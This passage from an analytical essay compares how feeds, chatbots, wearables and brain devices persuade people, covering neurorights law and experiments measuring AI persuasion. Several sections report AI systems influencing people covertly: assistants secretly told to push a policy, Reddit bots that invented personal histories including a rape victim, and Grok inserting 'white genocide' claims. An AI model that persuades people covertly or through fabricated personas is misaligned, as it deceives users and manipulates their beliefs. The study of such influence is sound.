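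The strongest counterexample is a 2016 study in which Colin Holbrook and colleagues reminded people of their own death, which tends to strengthen religious conviction, and used magnetic stimulation to reduce activity in a brain region that responds to threats. Compared with people who received sham stimulation, these participants then expressed less belief in God and were less hostile to an immigrant who had criticised their country. A preregistered replication in 2020 reproduced the effect on religious belief, though only in people who had been thinking about death, and did not reproduce the effect on group bias. Stimulation can evidently influence what people say they believe, but in this case it seems to have weakened a reaction to a threat, and the belief itself came from the participants' own lives.

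Animal research has gone further. The National Endowment for Democracy cites experiments that made mice eat against their will and gave them artificial memories of fear. In a well-known 2013 experiment, scientists genetically altered mice so that light could reactivate the cells involved in remembering one box. They reactivated those cells while shocking the mice in a different box, and the mice later froze in the first box, where nothing had hurt them. The scientists had installed a false association of their choosing, but this required genetic engineering, an optical fibre in the brain and a prior recording of which cells to use. The result was also only a fear of a place, which is much simpler than a political opinion.

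A more realistic danger is a device that crudely changes someone's mood while an ordinary message persuades them. Dana's headband could make her cheerful while the lender pitches the loan, and a cheerful person may check less carefully for drawbacks. The headband would not have to implant the belief that the loan is a good idea. The stimulation would change her mood without going through her reasoning, and the pitch would then persuade her through reasoning that the stimulation had weakened. No published experiment seems to have tested this combination with a commercial device.

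Someone could also attack an existing implant. The National Endowment for Democracy suggests that "brainjacking", the unauthorised control of another person's brain implant, might one day alter voters' memories or incentives, though it rightly calls this its most speculative concern. An attacker who gained access to a Parkinson's patient's device could cause pain, disable movement or perhaps trigger mania. These risks are good reasons to secure implants, but they have little bearing on elections.

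### Cognitive liberty and the proposed neurorights

Several scholars think the law should protect the mind more explicitly. In her 2023 book *The Battle for Your Brain*, the legal scholar Nita Farahany argues for a right to *cognitive liberty*, meaning self-determination over one's own brain and mental experiences. This would include the right to use or refuse neurotechnology. In 2017, Marcello Ienca and Roberto Andorno proposed four rights: cognitive liberty, mental privacy, mental integrity and psychological continuity, which protects a person's identity from changes they have not agreed to. A group around the neuroscientist Rafael Yuste campaigns for a partly different list of rights, covering mental privacy, personal identity, free will, fair access to enhancement and protection from bias.

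Under Ienca and Andorno's fairly narrow definition, somebody violates another person's *mental integrity* only if they directly manipulate that person's neural signals, without informed consent, and cause physical or psychological harm. Dana's headband meets the first two conditions, and perhaps the third if the debt makes her ill. The chatbot with a hidden sponsor does not meet the first condition, because it influences her with sentences. A right defined this way would not protect people from dishonest advice, which is the kind of influence current technology is best at.

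That is one reason critics doubt that new rights are necessary. Human rights law already protects privacy and freedom of thought, and the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights explicitly protects mental integrity. These critics think courts should work out how existing rights apply to brain data, and that a separate list of new rights might wrongly suggest that the existing ones don't apply. Defenders of new rights answer that judges have rarely had to say what freedom of thought forbids, so a company can't easily tell whether its headband violates it.

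Chile offers some evidence for each side of the debate over whether brain data needs new legal protection. It amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and the information that comes from it. In 2023 its Supreme Court ordered Emotiv to delete the brain data of Guido Girardi, a former senator who had bought one of the company's headsets. The court relied on both the amended article and the older right to privacy, which might have been enough on its own. California took a simpler route in 2024 by adding neural data to the sensitive information that its existing privacy law covers.

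UNESCO's Recommendation avoids part of the problem by also covering heart rate, eye movements and other data that can reveal mental states. According to UNESCO's national commissions, it asks governments to require explicit consent or another legal basis before anyone collects such data. It also asks them to make sure smart earbuds and glasses with neural sensors have a simple way to opt out. It warns against manipulation, especially by devices that exploit the brain's dopamine reward system. Employers may use neurotechnology only with workers who have freely agreed, and no one may use it for social control, such as enforcing political conformity. Healthy children should not receive it to improve their performance.

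These provisions would deal with a secret mood device more clearly than the EU's AI Act does, because they do not require proof of significant financial or other harm. But the Recommendation cannot prohibit anything, although the commissions' summary says that it "prohibits" coercion. UN News (2025) describes it as non-binding guidance on which countries can base their own policies. Inside Privacy's *UNESCO adopts first global framework on neurotechnology ethics* says that it also addresses research organisations and private companies, though it does not legally bind them either. Dana would need a national law to take the maker of her headband to court if it ignored the Recommendation.

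## Speed, intimacy and reach compared

The claim that newer tools influence people faster, more intimately and more widely than feeds needs three separate comparisons, because a technology can be strong in one respect and weak in another. A headband like Dana's would act on her more directly than a chatbot would, but a lender could use it only on people who wear one.

Speed includes the time a system takes to adapt after a person responds, and the time before that person's opinion or behaviour changes. Intimacy depends on how much information a system has about someone and how closely it interacts with them. Either can be high when the other is low. A credit bureau, for example, has a lot of information about people but never talks to them. Reach depends on how many people a system influences, how often, and whether they sought it out.

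In the table, "measured" means researchers recorded the effect or someone counted the people reached. "Inferred" means the entry follows from how the technology works or who uses it, and "unknown" means no published study seems to have settled the matter.

| | Feeds | Chatbots | Ambient devices | Neurotechnology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Speed:** how fast the system adapts | Inferred: when the feed refreshes | Measured: with each reply, in under a second | Inferred: within seconds, but slowly if it must learn what works on one person | Inferred: quickly in newer implants, which adjust to brain signals to treat symptoms |
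| **Speed:** how soon people change | Measured: feelings about the other party after a week, some opinions after seven | Measured: opinions after about ten minutes | Measured: 59 extra steps within half an hour; opinions in one 24-person experiment | Measured: despair within seconds in one patient. Unknown: political opinions that somebody else chose |
| **Intimacy:** whether personal data adds influence | Unknown: trials changed the whole ranking | Measured: 0.43 points in the largest political experiments | Unknown: the 24-person experiment changed data and instructions together | Unknown |
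| **Intimacy:** how closely it interacts | Inferred: not very, since it mostly shows other people's posts | Measured: some users become attached | Inferred: closely, since people may wear it all day | Measured: very closely in stimulators, which act on brain tissue |
| **Reach:** how many people | Measured: billions | Measured: hundreds of millions a week | Inferred: many wearers, but few devices that try to persuade them | Inferred: few, mostly patients |
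| **Reach:** how often it tries to influence them | Inferred: whenever they scroll | Measured: two or three hidden attempts in eight weeks in one trial | Measured: up to five walking prompts a day in one trial. Unknown: sales prompts | Unknown |
| **Reach:** whether they sought it out | Inferred: they open the app but don't choose most posts | Measured: 1.7% of targeted voters answered one campaign's chatbot | Measured: volunteers in health trials did. Unknown: customers | Inferred: patients seek treatment, not persuasion |

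Chatbots appear to change opinions far faster than feeds, but part of the difference comes from when researchers measured the effect. Chatbot experiments measure opinions as soon as the conversation ends, while the main feed experiments ran for a week or more. Ten minutes of scrolling might also change opinions a little, and that change might fade too.

The strongest evidence that these technologies change opinions comes from typed conversations with chatbots that knew very little about the person, and the evidence is weakest for the devices closest to the body and brain. This is almost the opposite of what people worried about intimacy would expect.

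### Against debaters and canvassers

The most demanding test of chatbots' persuasiveness so far compared them with people who persuade competitively or professionally. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 6,923 people for four experiments. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. They did not know whether their partner was a person or an AI.

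The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, and 19 canvassers from a fundraising firm who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The debaters chose the proposals they expected to argue best, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Compared with a non-political chat, the debaters moved people by 8.3 points and the canvassers moved them by 6.9. The AI models beat the debaters by 4.6 points and the canvassers by 5.9.

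The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters a coaching tool. It showed them how much each of their earlier conversations had changed the other person's view and what the AI would have written in their place. The debaters used more facts afterwards, but their 1.0-point improvement could have been due to chance, and the AI still led by 4.1 points.

The AI normally replied in under a second with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' length and pace, it did no better than the coached debaters. Checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and participants' ratings of how much they had learned and how strong the arguments were fell more than their ratings of how well the AI understood them.

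Speed therefore seems to matter here mainly because it lets a chatbot fit more claims into a conversation. But the researchers shortened the replies and delayed them at the same time, so they can't say which change mattered more. They also stopped people from pasting in text or typing while they waited, so a canvasser with prepared paragraphs might close part of the gap without AI.

A fast stream of claims could weaken reasoning by leaving people no time to think of objections. If the AI persuaded people this way, its influence should have faded faster than the human persuaders', because attitudes formed with little thought tend to fade sooner. Hackenburg and colleagues did not find faster fading when they contacted participants again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4, which they could not distinguish from zero. This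 is some evidence against the idea that the AI just overwhelmed people, but it is not strong because so little of either effect remained.

However, participants were poor at judging accuracy. Their views on whether a partner had lied or made things up barely correlated with the share of that partner's claims that were false (0.05).

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, for which the canvassers' firm had raised money for seven years. The AI increased donations by 21 pence per person and the canvassers by about 7 pence. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, Linch (2026) objects that giving away part of a pound may be a poor guide to ordinary donations. When participants received a new bonus about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on what they gave.

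The experiment also provides limited evidence about intimacy, because all the human persuaders were strangers to the people they talked to. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the AI might not be more persuasive than a friend or a family doctor.

### Petitions and votes

Signing a petition is a better test of real influence than moving a slider. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) studied petition signing among 14,779 British adults, using eight real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Some participants talked for about seven minutes to an AI that tried to persuade them to sign, while a control group talked to one about something non-political. To sign, people had to visit a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive updates from the organisation.

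The conversation made people more likely to sign, by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. *AI Now Out-Persuades Champion Debaters and Professional Fundraisers* (Faisal, 2026) gives the underlying figures from AISI's work as about 21% and 40%.

The AI increased signing mainly among people who already agreed with the cause, rather than by turning opponents into supporters. It changed opinions mainly among people who didn't already agree. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions, but the worst of eight strategies for getting signatures (16.2 points). The best strategy for getting signatures (23.7 points) let the model combine all the others, such as helping people plan when and how to act, or building up from small commitments to larger ones.

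The petition result is strong evidence that AI can change behaviour but weaker evidence that it bypasses reasoning. Someone who already opposes nuclear weapons and signs after a prompt is acting on their own view, much like a volunteer who takes a walk when an app suggests it. Asking for small commitments first is more suspect, because agreeing to one thing isn't necessarily a reason to agree to the next. But all eight strategies worked, including the factual one, so persuasion didn't depend on the suspect techniques.

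Voters' opinions of candidates are probably harder to change than their willingness to sign a petition. In experiments published in *Nature* in 2025, Hause Lin and colleagues randomly assigned voters in the United States, Canada and Poland to talk to an AI that supported one of the leading candidates in a national election. In the United States, the AI moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale, and likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards Trump. In Canada and Poland, it moved opposition voters by about 10 points. Americans had already heard a lot about both candidates, so the AI may have had less to add.

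According to Simon, these conversations changed candidate preferences more than traditional video adverts do, and they again persuaded people through relevant facts and evidence. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) describes the effects as several times larger than those of typical political adverts. But a voter has to take part in a conversation, while an advert can appear on a screen without anyone's agreement.

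### The attention bottleneck

The main objection to fears about AI persuasion is based on that difference. Simon argues that persuading people is the easy part and the difficulty is "getting hold of someone's attention in the first place". In all of these experiments, researchers paid people for their attention.

CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes chatbots that campaigns in the 2026 American midterm elections used to canvass voters by text message. The chatbots can hold thousands of conversations in a day. Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate in West Virginia, used them even though he told the reporter he was "personally pretty against AI". Apparently, a campaign with few volunteers can find the extra capacity hard to turn down.

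But few voters may want to talk to a chatbot. Tadepalli reports that in one campaign only 1.7% of targeted voters answered it, and only 10% to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. At those rates, a campaign that texted 100,000 people would get 1,700 replies, and 170 to 340 people would stay that long. An hour is a demanding standard, since the experiments produced their effects in about ten minutes, but even 1,700 people is a small audience for 100,000 texts.

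Tadepalli also looks for signs of AI persuasion in the election results. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated adverts, and Republicans accounted for about 90% of the spending. If the adverts had won many late converts, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted, but in key races the polls had underestimated Democrats by about four points. This is weak evidence about chatbots, because adverts don't adapt to a voter's objections and many other things affect both election results and polling errors.

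Foreign influence operations seem to have the same trouble finding an audience, even when AI makes their posts cheaper to produce. OpenAI's first report on operations that used its models covered five, and none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread. Some operators had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

### Eight weeks of hidden arguments

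*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* provides the best measurement of this bottleneck. The researchers chose universal basic income partly because it can come up naturally in conversations about jobs, money or AI, and they paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week with the assistant. Even so, participants whose assistant was told to argue for the policy averaged only 3.0 conversations that mentioned it over the eight weeks, and those whose assistant was told to argue against it averaged 1.8. In total, 40% never saw a mention.

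The hidden arguments moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how much people's answers typically vary.) One open conversation at the end moved other participants by 0.36 standard deviations. If opinions are treated as votes on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the shifts were about 1 and 21 percentage points. The smaller shift could easily be due to chance.

Missing exposure explains only part of that tenfold difference. If the hidden instruction affected only the 60% of people who saw a mention, its average effect on them was

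$$\frac{0.034}{0.60} \approx 0.057$$

standard deviations, which is still about a sixth of the effect of the open conversation. The rest of the difference probably arose because a remark in passing contains much less argument than a whole conversation. In a separate test before the main trial, the researchers gave participants a task that required them to discuss social media, and secretly instructed some of the assistants to be positive about it. This moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations compared with a balanced assistant, and some of the effect remained three weeks later. A hidden slant can evidently work quite well once the topic has come up.

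The researchers also tried to make the assistant familiar before it began to argue. They asked participants who already used another AI to bring over its summary of their preferences. Average trust in the new assistant rose only slightly during the first month, from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

### What a persuaded voter costs

A campaign may find it worthwhile to search for people who want to talk to a chatbot, even if there are few of them. Simon reports that Zhongren Chen and colleagues, in the *Journal of Experimental Political Science*, estimated that persuading a voter costs $48 to $75 with a chatbot, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 by traditional methods. At those rates, a campaign with $1 million could persuade about 13,000 to 21,000 voters with chatbots, compared with 10,000 by traditional methods.

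The cost of persuading one voter is roughly the cost of getting someone into a conversation divided by the chance that the conversation changes their vote:

$$\text{cost per persuaded voter} = \frac{\text{cost per conversation}}{\text{chance of changing a vote}}$$

If a campaign pays $3 to arrange each conversation and one conversation in 50 changes a vote, each persuaded voter costs $150. At $1 per conversation, the cost falls to $50. The computing is cheap, so the estimate depends heavily on what the campaign pays to get people's attention.

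An average cost also doesn't show how many voters are available at that price. The first thousand people to answer a chatbot may be curious about it, and the next thousand may need a reward. Chen and colleagues concluded that campaigns could scale up traditional methods much more easily than chatbots. In their experiments, chatbots were only about as persuasive as real campaign adverts once people had seen either, a less impressive result than the one in *Nature*. If chatbots are more persuasive now, the cost per persuaded voter has probably fallen, but the number of voters willing to talk to one may have stayed the same.

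### How many people have to finish the conversation

A simple calculation shows how much attention a campaign can afford to lose by using a chatbot. In the Levers experiments, a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message. Suppose the message moves each reader by $e$ points on average. If $n_m$ people read it and $n_c$ people complete the conversation, the conversation moves more opinion in total only if

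$$1.41\,e\,n_c > e\,n_m, \quad \text{so} \quad \frac{n_c}{n_m} > \frac{1}{1.41} \approx 0.71$$

With the larger advantage of 52%, the ratio has to exceed $1/1.52$, or about 0.66. For every 100 people who would read the message, at least 66 to 71 have to complete the conversation.

A text-message campaign would probably miss that target. Even if all of the 1.7% of voters who answered the campaign's chatbot had completed a full conversation, the chatbot would have moved less opinion than a message that 3% of the same voters read to the end.

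The calculation rests on several assumptions:

- The effects on paid participants also apply to people who read or talk by choice. Those who choose to talk might be unusually open to persuasion, or unusually fond of arguing.
- People who give up on a conversation or only skim the message don't change their minds at all.
- Both effects fade at the same rate.
- The advantage of conversation is the same for every subject, although the results of Akbulut and colleagues varied by topic and country.
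- The campaign cares about the total change in opinion. If it needs to win over a few firm opponents, it may prefer a method that moves fewer people further.

The persuasive advantage of conversation was also measured using models released by early 2025. If a conversation with a newer model were three times as persuasive as a message, only about 33 people would have to finish it for every 100 who read the message to match the message's total effect. A chatbot that most people ignore would still miss this lower target.

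The calculation is much less reassuring when people ask an assistant a question, such as which loan to take, because nobody has to win their attention first.

### Influence that leaves little evidence

One reply to Simon and Tadepalli is that successful hidden influence would leave few traces. The people affected wouldn't report it, and an election result can't show which votes a chatbot changed. AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* lists reports of state-linked actors, extremist groups and others already using AI to influence people, but notes that such examples don't show how well this works.

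The eight-week trial supports part of this reply. Even with a control group and 2,566 people in the final survey, the researchers could barely detect the hidden arguments' effect on opinions. An ordinary poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, so it would miss a 1-point shift. If a company changed the minds of 1% of its 50 million users, that would be 500,000 people, and pollsters would probably notice nothing unusual.

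But we would also expect little evidence if there were little influence, so the lack of evidence can't support the claim that influence is hidden. It can still limit how large any hidden influence could be, because a shift of 21 points across an electorate would have been hard to overlook, although a shift of 1 point could have gone unnoticed.

A company that tries to persuade its users about a particular subject also faces a trade-off between acting quickly and avoiding detection. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot on X, began to insert claims about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects, and users quickly noticed. Persuasion is harder to detect when a chatbot raises the subject only where it is relevant, but as the basic income trial showed, a relevant conversation may not occur for weeks.

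Reddit provided better conditions for hidden persuasion. Linch describes an experiment in which researchers in Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people post opinions and invite others to change their minds. The accounts apparently ranked at the 98th percentile of users for persuasiveness. Some invented personal histories, including one that posed as a rape victim. The researchers abandoned the study after a public backlash. The experiment is still evidence that AI can persuade people outside a paid survey without their knowing that AI is involved. The accounts did not have to win people's attention, because forum members were already asking for counterarguments.

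The reply is stronger for decisions that pollsters don't track, such as which loan a person chooses or which statistical method an analyst prefers. In Anthropic's coin-flip trial, an agent strongly influenced experts' methods, and hardly any of the experts mentioned it. That influence would have been almost impossible to find without the coin flips.

### When chatbots feed the feed

Companies can combine feeds and chatbots, which this comparison has so far treated as rivals. Suppose Dana tells an assistant that her car has broken down and that she can't afford the repair. The company's software labels her as interested in car repairs and credit, then adds those labels to the data its ranking model uses. The feed still estimates the chance $P_k(x)$ that she will respond to a post or advert, but now uses what she said as well as what she clicked. Loan adverts rise to the top of her screen.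 If she taps one, it may open a chat with the lender's bot.

Each technology then makes up for a weakness of the other. The assistant can learn from one sentence what a feed might take days to infer from clicks. The feed can show Dana a loan she has not asked for, and the lender's chatbot can answer her objections.

Companies have begun to build parts of this system. Since 16 December 2025, Meta has used conversations with its AI assistant to choose posts and adverts on Facebook and Instagram in most countries. In the company's example, someone who chats about hiking later sees hiking groups, posts about trails and adverts for boots. Meta said it would not use conversations about subjects such as politics, religion or health to show people adverts, but it did not name money worries among the exceptions. In February 2026, OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT in the United States, matched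 to the subject of the conversation. It says the adverts do not influence the answers and advertisers can't see people's chats.

Political campaigns use conversations in a similar way. According to NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026), campaigns use chatbots to learn what each voter wants from a representative, then use that information to shape later messages. When a voter asks a bot about police reform, the campaign also treats the question as a survey response, which the voter may not realise.

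This could be ordinary representation, since candidates should want to know what voters care about. It becomes more troubling if a campaign uses the answers to tell each voter only about the policies they will like, because voters who see different selections can't easily compare them. It would also be hidden influence in Susser and colleagues' sense if voters could not reasonably guess why the bot was collecting their answers.

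The basic income trial provides a rare measurement of how feed-like features can extend a chatbot's reach. After five weeks, only a third of the participants with a persuasive assistant had seen the policy mentioned. The researchers then added an economics story to the platform's personalised news digest and suggested economic topics on its home page. Within three weeks, the share had risen to 60%. They estimate that without these changes, reaching as many people would have taken 11 more weeks.

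Every participant received both features, which made people more likely to discuss the economy and so gave the hidden instruction more opportunities to influence them. Neither feature argued for or against basic income. The total effect on opinion remained small, so extra exposure alone did not make the assistant highly persuasive. But a company that controls both a popular feed and an assistant could prompt such discussions far more often than the study did.

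Combining the two also makes influence harder to trace. Dana's assistant might give her honest advice about the repair, and the loan advert in her feed might be accurate and clearly labelled. An auditor who checked each separately would find nothing wrong and could miss that the advert appeared because of what she had told the assistant. To measure the effect, the company would have to keep chat data out of the ranking for a random group of users, then compare what they saw and bought with what other users saw and bought.
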